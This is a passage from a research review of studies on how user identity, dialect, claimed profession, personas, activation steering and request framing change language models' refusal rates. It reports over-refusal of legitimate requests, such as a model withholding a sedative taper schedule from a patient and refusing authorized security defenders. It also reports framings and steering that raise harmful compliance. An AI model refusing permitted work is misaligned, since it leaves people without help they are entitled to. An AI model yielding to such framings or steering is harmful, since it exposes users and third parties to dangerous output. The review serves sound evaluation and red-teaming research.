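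Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright, so very few looked like safety refusals. In the other 97.8%, Gemma asked for the full prompt, said it did not understand, or otherwise put off the task. Outright refusals were most common with the White bio, but there were too few to conclude much from this.

Haq and Saldías count these replies as refusals because the user did not get the sentence he asked for. They add that a real need for clarification would not depend on the user's race. This is a good argument that the bio caused the difference and that the burden on Black users is real, but it doesn't show that safety training was responsible. A bio may simply make Gemma more likely to respond as if in a conversation, and so to treat half a sentence as a message sent too early. Some completed answers fit this explanation. In one, with the Black bio, Gemma finished a sentence about anarchism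 in Algeria, offered to say more and wished the user luck with his sales work.

Some evidence does suggest that caution about sensitive topics played a part. When the prompt included a bio, Gemma refused political sentences 8.2 points more often than sentences about gender. But political sentences might also be harder to complete for reasons unrelated to safety.

Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect text with the help of language models and checked it against linguists' descriptions of AAVE and Singlish. They did not recruit native speakers because they wanted the wording to vary as little as possible. Only the instruction was in dialect, while the unfinished sentence stayed in standard English. Each dialect had only one instruction, so the Singlish result could come from that instruction's particular wording, which might have made the task clearer to Gemma.

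The design also leaves out users who both write in a nonstandard dialect and have a bio, such as a Black user who writes in AAVE and whose stored profile mentions his race. It covers only six of the 12 combinations of three dialects and four bio options (including no bio), so the results can't show whether dialect and bio interact.

### Earlier results from GPT-3.5

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, ran an earlier and much larger test of stated identity, with more than 225,000 requests. They tested GPT-3.5, which was the free version of ChatGPT at the time and is now long out of date. In each conversation, a simulated user briefly stated an age, gender, ethnicity, political view or favorite American football team. The user then asked for a political argument or for information that OpenAI's rules restricted (a mild example was how people cheat on tests).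 GPT-4o labeled the replies and counted a polite change of subject as a refusal.

Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some but not all trial personas. This selection makes differences between users easier to detect, but also larger than they would be over ordinary requests.

Political identity had the clearest effect on refusal. GPT-3.5 refused to argue for conservative positions 44% of the time when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. For liberal positions, it refused conservative users 68% of the time and liberal users 40%. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that a model adapts its answers to the views a user seems to hold.

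Demographic effects were less certain. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often for women than for men, and least often for the oldest group, aged 55 to 64. It refused Asian-American users more than other ethnic groups on every kind of request. However, ChatGPT wrote only five personas for each group. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of personas from the same ethnic group, the refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly, so the gap between men and women on these requests might come from the particular personas ChatGPT wrote. The personas' introductions also differed in what they included. For example, the women mentioned their gender and the men did not, and every Asian-American persona named the country the family came from. Results for political requests were more reliable, since GPT-3.5 treated two sets of personas from the same group similarly.

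Li and colleagues also asked whether GPT-3.5 inferred politics from other facts about a user. They gave each group a score:

C = average over personas of [ρ(r, r_con) − ρ(r, r_lib)]

Here r is the list of a persona's refusal rates on each request, r_con and r_lib are the average lists for openly conservative and openly liberal personas, and ρ is the correlation between two lists. A higher C means that GPT-3.5's refusals followed the conservative pattern more closely. Older, White and male personas scored higher than younger, Black and female ones, which matches how these groups tend to vote in the United States. The one Cuban-American persona scored well above the other Latin American ones, and Cuban Americans are also more Republican than other Hispanic Americans.

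Football teams had a similar effect. Fans of teams with more conservative supporters got higher scores (ρ = 0.42, p = 0.02), and GPT-3.5 treated Dallas Cowboys fans much like declared conservatives. A favorite team could therefore act as a proxy for politics even though the user had said nothing political. But inferred politics can't explain every difference between teams. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans on both conservative requests (by 7 points) and liberal ones (by 10 points). If it had been responding only to inferred politics, it should have refused Eagles fans more often on one of the two.

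Unlike in the Gemma experiment, adding an introduction did not raise GPT-3.5's overall refusal rate, though it did make the model use fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The large effect of any bio on Gemma may therefore be specific to that model or task. Li and colleagues did not test dialect, and they warned that more natural signals of identity might have stronger or weaker effects.

### Unequal refusal and unequal protection

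Gemma refused harmless requests from some users more often than from others. A model may also help some users with harmful requests more than others, but tests that use only harmless requests can't show whether it does.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested whether a user's stated identity changes how often models help with illegal acts. They wrote 5,747 requests for such help, based on court judgments from China and the United States, and added statements about the user. An LLM judge decided whether each reply gave assistance. On the US requests, GPT-4o and o3-mini helped non-White users significantly more often than White users, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference of 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 to 5.4 for o3-mini. These effects are modest, and the models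 often gave illegal help anyway. GPT-4o did so for about 43% of US requests in the main test.

In both countries, the models gave illegal help significantly more often to non-religious users than to religious ones, and more often to users in low-prestige jobs than to those in high-prestige ones. On the Chinese requests, GPT-4o helped elderly users 4 to 7 points more often than young adults, and DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar gap, but the age differences on the US requests were not significant. There were no significant differences between men and women in either country, or between Han Chinese and ethnic minorities.

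If the race results from both experiments hold more widely, some non-White users could get more refusals of harmless requests and also more help with harmful ones. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not show that any single model does both. All the models Wang and colleagues used for the identity tests now have successors.

There is even less evidence on dialect and harmful output. Haq and Saldías report that answers to AAVE and Singlish instructions were less "sanitized", but they measured this with a classifier that scores how negatively a text portrays people. On its scale from 0 to 1, answers to AAVE instructions scored 0.006 higher than the control, and answers to Singlish instructions scored 0.016 higher. Accuracy can also make a sentence score as more negative, for instance if it mentions a politician's conviction. Haq and Saldías leave open whether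 the effect would extend to malicious requests.

In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese and tested them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Translation alone produced harmful answers 0% to 8% of the time, close to the rates in English and Mandarin. For West Africa, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* notes that the most comparable earlier study tested one model on a small set of requests and left out Nigerian Pidgin.

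Researchers have better data on the filters that screen prompts for image generators, though these results don't directly show how a chat model replies. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) translated 4,616 prompts into five English dialects and ran them through three text filters. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAVE and 43.8% in Chicano English, though it flagged fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful prompts in some dialects, catching 30.0% in standard English but 26.9% in AAVE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. The third filter, LatentGuard, caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in AAVE than in standard English. The researchers count this difference as a bias, but it also means better detection.

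To check whether the filters were reacting to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added typos to the standard English prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a similarity score. The typos changed NSFW-T's rate on harmless prompts by less than half a point, so features of the dialects must have caused most of the increase. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them, so these features may partly reflect GPT-5.4's idea of how speakers of AAVE or Chicano English write.

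## Does a claimed profession change what a model will say?

A nurse who asks about overdoses may need a fuller answer than a worried parent, and her job is a good reason to give her one. A claimed profession therefore differs from a stated race or gender, which rarely affects what a user needs to know. But a model usually can't verify the claim, so it can't treat an honest psychiatrist differently from an impostor who sends the same message.

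Suppose that a share q of the people who claim a credential really hold it. A full answer does each of them an amount of good B, and does an amount of harm L whenever the claim is false. On average, a full answer does more good than harm if

qB > (1 − q)L

If q is 0.9, refusing is better only when answering one false claim does more than nine times as much harm as answering one true claim does good. Whether it does depends heavily on the topic, since L is small for facts in a free patient manual and enormous for help with a weapon. It also depends on how models behave, because if claiming a profession reliably gets people better answers, more people will lie about theirs and q will fall.

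### Patients and doctors in IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much models tell patients and doctors about the same clinical problem. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios, and in most of them the clinically indicated answer conflicts with the caution that safety training encourages. Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 matched pairs, in which a layperson (usually the patient) asks the question in one version and a doctor consults the model in the other. The main run sent every scenario ten times to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. The results date from February 2026, and most of these models now have successors.

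Most safety tests score only the harm in what a model says. IatroBench also scores omissions, from 0 for a reply that gives the user a workable way forward to 4 for one that doesn't engage at all. A reply scores 3 if it sends users to help they have already said they can't get. Gringras also listed six to eight critical actions that a good reply to each scenario should take, and marked the ones that conflict with safety training. Claude Opus 4.6 graded these actions and gave the main harm scores, and Gemini 3 Flash scored harm separately as an LLM judge.

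Gringras registered eight hypotheses and their tests before the main data collection, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. The registration ruled out using pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis come from a pilot. The study found no support for one of the registered predictions, that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors, but five models were too few for a good test.

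In one pair of scenarios, a patient is running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the first available appointment falls after the supply ends. When the patient asked for a schedule for gradually reducing the dose, Opus refused in all five graded replies. It did warn against stopping abruptly, list signs of an emergency and suggest ways to get a short-term prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about a patient in the same position, Opus gave a schedule in all five replies, while warning that reducing the dose so fast was unsafe or lacked evidence. The average omission score was 2.0 for the patient's version and 0.2 for the psychiatrist's.

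Other models differed in what they told each person. In the graded replies, Gemini 3 Pro gave neither the psychiatrist nor the patient a schedule, and it advised the psychiatrist to arrange a short-term prescription. DeepSeek calculated an equivalent dose of another drug for the psychiatrist and told the patient to go to urgent care.

Whether Opus failed the patient is debatable. Gringras's own reference answer calls the short taper an incomplete emergency measure, and no guideline validates it. Two physicians and Gemini 3 Flash scored one of Opus's refusals, and all three gave it 0 for omission. Their rubric caps the score at 1 if the reply offers at least one practical way forward, and the patient had not ruled out going to an emergency department.

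### What the 13.1-point gap rests on

The main evidence that models hold back from laypeople is the share of critical actions that their replies completed, with half credit for partial ones:

| Critical actions | Layperson's version | Doctor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Collide with safety training | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Do not collide | 71.2% | 72.9% |

On actions that conflict with safety training, laypeople got 13.1 points less than doctors. On the others, the difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that caution is responsible, because both rows should show a similar gap if models simply wrote better answers for doctors.

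However, these figures cover only 8 of the 22 pairs and leave out GPT-5.2. Gringras reports strong statistical significance across the 40 combinations of pair and model. But treating each of the eight pairs as one observation weakens the evidence that the gap is larger for colliding actions (p = 0.07), so the result may depend on which cases were chosen. The pattern also varies by model. DeepSeek did 18 points better for doctors than for laypeople on colliding actions and almost no better on the others. Opus did 16 points better for doctors on colliding actions and 12 points better on the others. Gringras treats Opus as a clear case of selective withholding, but in these pairs it gave doctors better answers on both kinds of action.

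The omission scores depend heavily on the grader. Averaged over five models, the gap was 0.38 points when Opus graded and 0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash did. The grader also changed whether Opus or Llama 4 had the larger gap. When Opus graded, the gap was 0.65 for its own replies and 0.38 for Llama 4's. When Gemini 3 Flash graded, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.83. Llama 4 did badly in both versions when Opus graded, so its gap could reflect poor medical knowledge as well as caution.

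Besides the claimed profession, the doctor's version of each prompt changes the tone, the kind of request, at least one clinical detail and whether a clinician is looking after the patient. The 13.1 points therefore measure the combined effect of all these changes. Gringras tried to separate them by rewriting five cases as questions from a professional outside medicine and from a layperson who knew pharmacology. But only Gemini 3 Flash graded these replies, and it had already given most models' original replies to laypeople omission scores near zero, so the scores could barely improve.

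Technical failures can distort such a comparison, as they did for GPT-5.2, which returned blank replies to 73 of 220 doctors' prompts and none of the 220 laypeople's. Nearly all the blank replies had reached the output length limit, and Gringras could not tell whether a filter had removed the text or the model had never produced any. Because each blank gets the worst score on the omission scale, GPT-5.2 appears to help laypeople more than doctors. With the blanks excluded, it helped doctors more, as the other five models did.

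### The eating-disorder study

IatroBench assumes that the doctor is genuine. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the claim may be a pretext. They gave three small open models from 2024 a set of 11,712 prompts, each combining a context with a request. Some contexts gave an ordinary goal, such as eating well, and others disclosed an eating disorder. In a third, misleading group, the user claimed to be a specialist doctor, said that a professional had approved the request, or asked on behalf of a friend. The user asked either for information, such as a meal plan (sometimes a dangerously restrictive one), or for permission to eat a particular item.

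One of the study's authors, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies. The clinician rated all 60 full refusals as safe, but only 93 of the 208 replies that gave advice. Some of the unsafe replies recommended professional help and then supplied a meal plan. These ratings compare models and levels of risk, so they don't show whether a claimed profession led to more unsafe advice.

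Pucci and colleagues report that false professional authority substantially increased Qwen's compliance, while Gemma kept refusing. Qwen fully answered 94% of prompts with a claim of authority and 48% of prompts without one. But the two groups contained different requests. Every prompt with a claim of authority asked for information, while most of the others asked for permission, which Qwen refused far more often. The published counts make a fairer comparison possible. These are the shares of prompts that got a full answer:

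| Model | Claim of authority | No claim, all requests | No claim, information requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 94% | 48% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 16% | 7% |

Claiming a profession did not increase full answers to information requests in any of the three models. Qwen's apparent increase came from the mix of requests. Gemma gave few full answers to users who claimed no profession, and those users probably had not mentioned an eating disorder, so we can learn little from its refusals about how it treats doctors.

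Most of the prompts counted as claims of authority also seem not to involve a claimed profession. The templates combine six disorder names with four requests to produce only 24 prompts in which the user claims to be a doctor. The other 600 match the number of prompts in which a user discloses an eating disorder and says a dietitian recommended asking. The study is therefore poor evidence that Qwen complies when users falsely claim a profession. Citing a dietitian's recommendation still matters, because people with eating disorders may do so to get advice that would harm them.

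### Cybersecurity and biology

No published experiment in cybersecurity or biology appears to have changed only the user's claimed profession and tested models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study in cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), concerns permission to do a task. It analyzed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

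Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. Alternatively, students may have mentioned authorization when they expected their request to look suspicious. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. That supports their explanation, but if they retried only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that both mentioned authorization and used words such as "exploit", but the other published rates imply that this figure comes from about ten requests.

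Newer studies in biology measure refusals, but not how a user's claimed credentials affect them. *BioTIER* (2026) includes 398 prompts that models should refuse "for general users", which implies that the right answer for a specialist could be different. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on matched requests that differed in how dangerous the biological target was. They kept the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) constant, and chose not to describe the model as an expert in it because that might have reduced refusals. In a smaller check with four other system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in the Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points in the others. A developer's instructions can therefore greatly change refusal rates in biology, but these results don't show whether a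 user's claimed profession would do the same.

A professional's vocabulary may also make a model more likely to refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models that refused more of its simulated threats also refused more routine research tasks (r = 0.91), and attributed this to the wording of the requests. The correlation could also arise because some models are stricter overall. Still, technical language is a possible confounder in both fields, since a user who writes like a specialist may seem more credible but also use more words that trigger refusals.

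### Two readings of the gap

The IatroBench results could mean that models adapt sensibly to the reader. A psychiatrist can monitor the patient and change the plan if it goes wrong, so the same schedule is riskier for a patient who is alone. Opus's replies to the patient fit this interpretation because they explained the danger and suggested ways to reach a prescriber.

On the other reading, the model withholds information from people who need it unless they claim a professional title, which anyone can do falsely. Gringras points out that giving patients less makes sense only if a clinician will supply the rest, and these scenarios describe people who struggle to reach one. Without the model's guidance, some of them may get none. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue more generally, in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, that a system deserves reliance only if it treats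 users as people with knowledge of their own and doesn't discount their experience. Their argument would support this criticism.

The existing results don't settle which reading is right, because both predict a larger gap on actions that conflict with safety training, where supervision often matters most. There is also little evidence that a title works as a password. The fairer comparison in the eating-disorder study shows no increase, and authorization was associated with more refusals in the cybersecurity data. In Wang and colleagues' study of illegal requests, models gave more help to users in low-prestige jobs than to those in high-prestige ones.

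A better experiment would keep the request and the clinical facts fixed and add or remove one sentence stating the user's profession. It would separately vary whether the user shows medical knowledge and whether a clinician is supervising. If models adapt to the reader, knowledge and supervision should change the answer, and the stated profession should add little once the model has that information. If models instead give otherwise withheld information to anyone who claims the profession, the claim should change the answer even when the user is unsupervised and shows no medical knowledge.

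A study could also test claims that deserve little weight. A model has no reason to tell a user more about tapering a sedative because she is a tax lawyer, and it should give no weight to a claim of expertise from someone who gets basic facts wrong. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading would also need to judge whether each reply was the best one for the person described, because a difference between two replies doesn't show which is wrong.

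Testing the effect of a claimed credential therefore takes more than comparing messages with and without one. Useful conditions are no claim, a relevant profession, an irrelevant profession, and a relevant profession that the rest of the message contradicts. If the product checks who its users are and passes the result to the model, as a hospital system might, testers can add a verified profession as a fifth condition. Campbell and colleagues note that authorization in real security work is explicit and open to audit, so some products could supply this information. Comparing a verified credential with the same credential merely claimed would show whether a model gives more weight to verification.

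## How much do role-play and the framing of a request matter?

Besides the user's claimed profession, a tester can vary the model's persona, whether the request is set in fiction, and the user's stated purpose. People often call all three role-play, and one prompt can combine them. For example, a user who asks a model to play a detective in a short story for a writing class has assigned a persona, set a fictional scene and stated a purpose.

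Personas and stated purposes can each change a model's behavior by tens of percentage points, and the direction depends on the persona or purpose. An invented setting had a smaller and less consistent effect in the one experiment discussed below.

### Personas in the system prompt

For *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personas based on psychology's Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten personas were high or low on one trait. Fourteen combined several traits, and four of these imitated callous or manipulative personality types such as narcissism. The last was a neutral, helpful assistant with moderate traits.

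For each persona, four open-weight models received about 380 harmful requests on subjects from medicine to cybersecurity, and an LLM judge counted the unsafe replies. The paper calls the share of unsafe replies the attack success rate, but it is a harmful-response rate, because the personas were the only attack.

The researchers imposed each persona in three ways. The first was a system prompt of about 50 words describing the personality. The second added five harmless example exchanges in character. The third was activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model as it answers, without changing the prompt. The table gives the neutral persona's harmful-response rate, then the average over the other 24 personas for each method.

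| Model | Neutral persona (system prompt) | System prompt | System prompt and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

In Llama, the oldest of the four models, a persona in the system prompt raised the average from 3.3% to 17.3%. The increase was larger in the other three, at 21 to 25 points. The example exchanges removed most of the increase in Llama and all of it in Gemma, but little of it in the Qwen models. Some of this reduction came from the examples themselves. With similar examples that had no personality in them, Llama's rate was 2.8%, slightly below the neutral persona's.

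The averages depend on which personas the researchers chose. They picked extreme ones to make effects easier to see, and nine of the 24 are low in conscientiousness. In Llama, the rate ranged from 2.7% for an agreeable persona to 41.4% for a careless one. A company that gives its shopping assistant a kind personality shouldn't expect a 14-point increase, but it can't assume that such a personality is safe either, because the agreeable persona raised the rate by 6 to 7 points in the Qwen models.

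The effects of single traits also did not reliably predict the effects of combinations. Gemma gave harmful answers 14.5% of the time with a calm persona and 12.3% with a conscientious and agreeable one, both close to its neutral rate. With a persona that had all three traits, the rate was 47.8%. Both Qwen models showed the same jump. A tester who varied one trait at a time would have missed this jump, though each persona had only one description, so the wording of that description could be the cause.

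### Why steering changed the ranking

When system prompts set the persona, largely the same personas were most dangerous in all four models. The rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.76 between models from different families and 0.96 between the two Qwen models. Steering changed the order. In Llama, the personas that were safest when set by system prompt tended to be the most dangerous when induced by steering (r = −0.49, p = 0.015), although the rank correlation was less conclusive (ρ = −0.37, p = 0.07).

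The clearest case is what Li and colleagues call the prosocial persona paradox. When a system prompt gave Llama a conscientious and agreeable persona, its harmful-response rate was 3.7%, but steering it toward the same persona produced a rate of 81.8%, the highest of any persona. For the careless persona, the rate was lower with steering (29.5%) than with a system prompt (41.4%).

To steer a model toward a trait, the researchers found a direction for it in much the same way as the study of low-resource languages found its harmfulness direction, this time from 200 pairs of sentences showing high and low levels of the trait. They then added the directions for a persona's traits while the model answered:

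h′ = h + α Σ d_t v_t

Here h is again the model's activations, v_t is the direction for trait t, and d_t is +1 for a high level of the trait and −1 for a low one. The strength, α, was 1 in the main test.

A system prompt works through the meaning of its words, so a model told to be organized and kind refuses much as such a person might. Steering works through geometry. If r is a similar direction that points toward refusal, steering changes the refusal score h · r by

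α Σ d_t (v_t · r)

In Llama, v_t · r averaged −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness and +0.08 for neuroticism. Steering toward both high conscientiousness and agreeableness therefore lowers the refusal score by about 0.27, even though the names of these traits suggest someone who follows rules.

This account explains only part of the result. It roughly predicts the order of the single traits, and high neuroticism, which should raise refusal, did have the lowest harmful-response rate under steering (8.7%). But low conscientiousness should raise refusal even more, and its harmful-response rate was 29.5%, compared with 3.8% for the neutral persona in a steering test. Steering seems to weaken Llama's refusals in most directions, and the geometry helps explain by how much.

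Steering might have imposed the personas more strongly than the system prompts did. To check this, the researchers had a language model rate how strongly each personality showed in replies to harmless prompts. Of the steering strengths tried, a strength of 1 matched the system prompts most closely overall, though the match was worst for the conscientious and agreeable persona. A test of five personas at a quarter of the usual strength provides better evidence. Harmful answers averaged only 11.3% in that test, and the ranking was still reversed.

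The paradox also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, where the rate for the conscientious and agreeable persona rose from 6.3% with a system prompt to 51.2% with steering at strength 1. It didn't appear in Gemma, where every steered persona had a rate between 9.5% and 11.7%, or in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. The paradox is a risk to check for in each model, but only where someone can steer it, which requires access to the model's internals that ordinary users of a hosted chatbot don't have.

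Other work supports treating the method as a separate attribute. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also finds that steering toward a compliant persona strongly suppresses refusal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a prompt assigning an evil persona produced no harmful compliance on its own, and in a sample reply the model refused the role. Steering raised compliance to 95% with the evil persona but only to 45% with the default assistant, so the prompt mattered once steering had weakened refusal.

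### Personas and invented groups in a psychology experiment

A persona can also reduce refusals of harmless requests. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on language models. In one, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of its own group and another group. The model often declined, which was over-refusal because the task could hurt nobody.

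Bose varied the persona, the groups, and whether the prompt named the psychological study. The agreeable persona was warm and cooperative, and the disagreeable one was skeptical and independent. The textbook groups were admirers of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, while the invented groups had nonsense names and a coin flip decided who belonged to them. These are the refusal rates, each from 160 trials:

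| Groups | Study named | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both personas lowered refusal in every row. Refusal averaged 16.9% without a persona, 2.1% with the agreeable one and 3.3% with the disagreeable one. The agreeable persona might have worked as an instruction to cooperate, but that can't explain why the disagreeable one also lowered refusal. In another of Bose's experiments, where a peer asked for a costly favor, the agreeable persona always agreed and the disagreeable one almost never did. Perhaps any assigned identity makes the model treat the task as a game. Bose notes that testing this would require a persona with no personality, such as just a name. The result comes from one model and a harmless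 task, so it doesn't show that these personas would increase harmful answers.

The same table offers some evidence about fictional settings. Without a persona, switching from textbook to invented groups raised refusal by 5 points when the prompt didn't name the study and lowered it by 14 points when it did. The 5-point rise could be chance. Bose suggests that when the groups were invented, naming the study made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. If so, the effect of an invented setting depends on what other information the model has about the task. The comparison is an imperfect test of fiction because the prompt didn't tell a story, and the textbook and invented groups also differed in how people came to belong to them.

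### Seven framings of the same request

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested how the framing of a request changes refusal in four recent models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3). The prompts asked the models to deflect a claim with a dishonest argument, in most cases whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) or a red herring (changing the subject). The 80 claims ranged from plain facts, such as who won the 2022 World Cup, to disputed policies and obvious falsehoods. Kanke put every claim into seven framings and collected 23,990 replies.

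DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, whatever the framing. The other two models varied enormously:

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| User runs a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Model is a debate coach teaching students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| User states an intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Model chooses the fallacy | 0.8% | 1.3% |
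| No fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| No fallacy named, political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The claims mattered much less than the framings. Averaged over all four models and all prompts, refusal ranged from 19.3% for one claim to 30.3% for another. Two of the models hardly ever refuse, which narrows this range, so I compare it with the range for framings averaged over the same four models. That range was about four times as wide, from about 0% for the coach to 46% for the named-fallacy campaign prompts.

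This shows that the subject of the claim had little effect on refusal. It doesn't show that models ignore the harm in a request, because every prompt asked for the same kind of dishonest argument. Refusal did vary with the fallacy requested. With the plain framing, Claude refused 96.5% of requests for an ad hominem attack and 1.5% of requests for a red herring. Some of that gap may be because only the ad hominem prompts named a (fictional) opponent.

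Kanke cautions that the framings change the role, the output format, the naming of a target and the stated intent all at once, so the results show sensitivity to the request's structure as a whole. The caution applies most to the coach framing, which gives the model a role, states a teaching purpose and asks for an example instead of a usable reply. Any of these could have removed the refusals.

The campaign framings are easier to interpret because they add one sentence about the user's purpose to an otherwise identical prompt. When the prompt named a fallacy, that sentence raised refusal by 48 points in Claude and 67 in GPT-5.5. When the prompt didn't name one, refusal rose by 4.5 points in Claude and 89 in GPT-5.5. The effect of a stated purpose depends on the model and the rest of the request.

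Models refused less often with the coach framing, but 89% to 99% of their replies, depending on the model, named the fallacy while demonstrating it. GPT-5.5 produced fallacies without any label or disclaimer in about 38% of replies with the plain framing and in less than 1% with the coach framing. The coach framing therefore makes GPT-5.5 look less safe to a tester who counts refusals, but safer to one who counts unmarked fallacies. Which count is better depends on the use, since a label helps a student but a campaigner can delete it. Both counts come from LLM judges, which agreed closely with each other, but Kanke did not check them against human ratings.

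### Which features of a request go with refusal

Changing one feature of a request at a time can show which parts of its framing matter. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) did this with requests for help with research misconduct, such as hiding how a dataset was made. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4o.

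When asked directly, the models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct, yet they refused only 33% of those requests when told to carry them out. They also labeled about a quarter of the harmless requests as misconduct, so the 91% partly reflects a tendency to answer yes.

Meguimtsop and Acuna labeled each request for nine features, such as whether it stated a motive, and estimated how each feature was associated with refusal among requests with the same explicitness, type of misconduct and user intent. Then they had a language model rewrite requests to change one of four features. They checked whether the rest had stayed the same, which left 116 of the 200 selected prompts.

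| Change to the request | Refusal before | Refusal after | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for it to be done | 52% | 88% | 32 |
| States the facts that the output would hide | 49% | 65% | 32 |
| States the user's personal motive | 55% | 63% | 39 |
| Gives improving the document, not misleading others, as the goal | 44% | 41% | 13 |

The effects of rewriting prompts agree fairly well with the associations. Questions about acceptability were refused 33 points more often than instructions, and rewriting instructions as questions raised the refusal rate by 36 points. The agreement makes it more likely that the features themselves affect refusal. But the rewriting model declined to edit 40 of the prompts, which were probably among the most blatant, so the effects may differ for those.

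The largest effect, a 36-point increase in refusals, came from asking the model whether an act is acceptable. A model can answer that question fully by saying no. If the judge counted such answers as refusals, much of the increase reflects the change of task, and the model may have become no more cautious. The other changes kept the task the same. Stating the hidden facts or the motive gave the model more evidence of wrongdoing, and it refused more often.

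A more innocent goal had no clear effect, though 13 prompts are too few to settle the matter. The campaign sentence in Kanke's test had a large effect, but it added a suspicious purpose to a request that had none. This rewrite replaced a bad purpose with a good one and left the misconduct in place. A tester therefore can't treat "purpose stated" as a single condition with one effect.

### Splitting role-play into attributes

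An input model should therefore have no attribute called "role-play". These attributes can replace it:

| Attribute | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Persona assigned to the model | none, neutral assistant, bare name, kind and careful, careless or hostile |
| Method of imposing the persona | system prompt, system prompt with example exchanges, steering |
| Setting | real, invented |
| Stated purpose | none, teaching, campaigning, open intent to harm |
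| Form of the request | carry out the task, give an example, judge whether it is acceptable |

No persona and a neutral persona need to be separate levels, because Li and colleagues used a neutral persona as their baseline, while Bose found a large difference between having a persona and having none. The input model needs constraints so that the method applies only when there is a persona, and steering applies only when the tester or deployer can change the model's activations. The user's claimed profession also stays separate from the persona, because telling a model that the user is a coach is different from telling it to act as one.

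The form of a request, such as whether it asks for an example, a finished piece of work or a verdict, is separate from role-play, but framings often change it by accident. A tester should keep the form fixed while measuring the other attributes. If it varies, the tester needs to score the replies for what they contain, because these forms aren't equally useful to someone who means harm.

The coach framing, for instance, could be split into a role for the model, a teaching purpose and a request for an example. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight versions. Kanke's plain framing has none of the three elements and the coach framing has all of them. Testing the other six versions would show whether one element removes the refusals alone or only together with another. If the role is enough, testers should look next at system prompts that assign teaching roles. If the purpose is enough,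 users can produce the same effect in any product by saying that they teach.

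## Does safety weaken as a conversation gets longer?

The framings in the previous section each fit into one message, but many conversations with a model are much longer. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and "can be less reliable in long interactions" (quoted in Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026, *Is Length Really A Liability?*). In experiments with simulated users, longer conversations are also more likely to contain a harmful reply.

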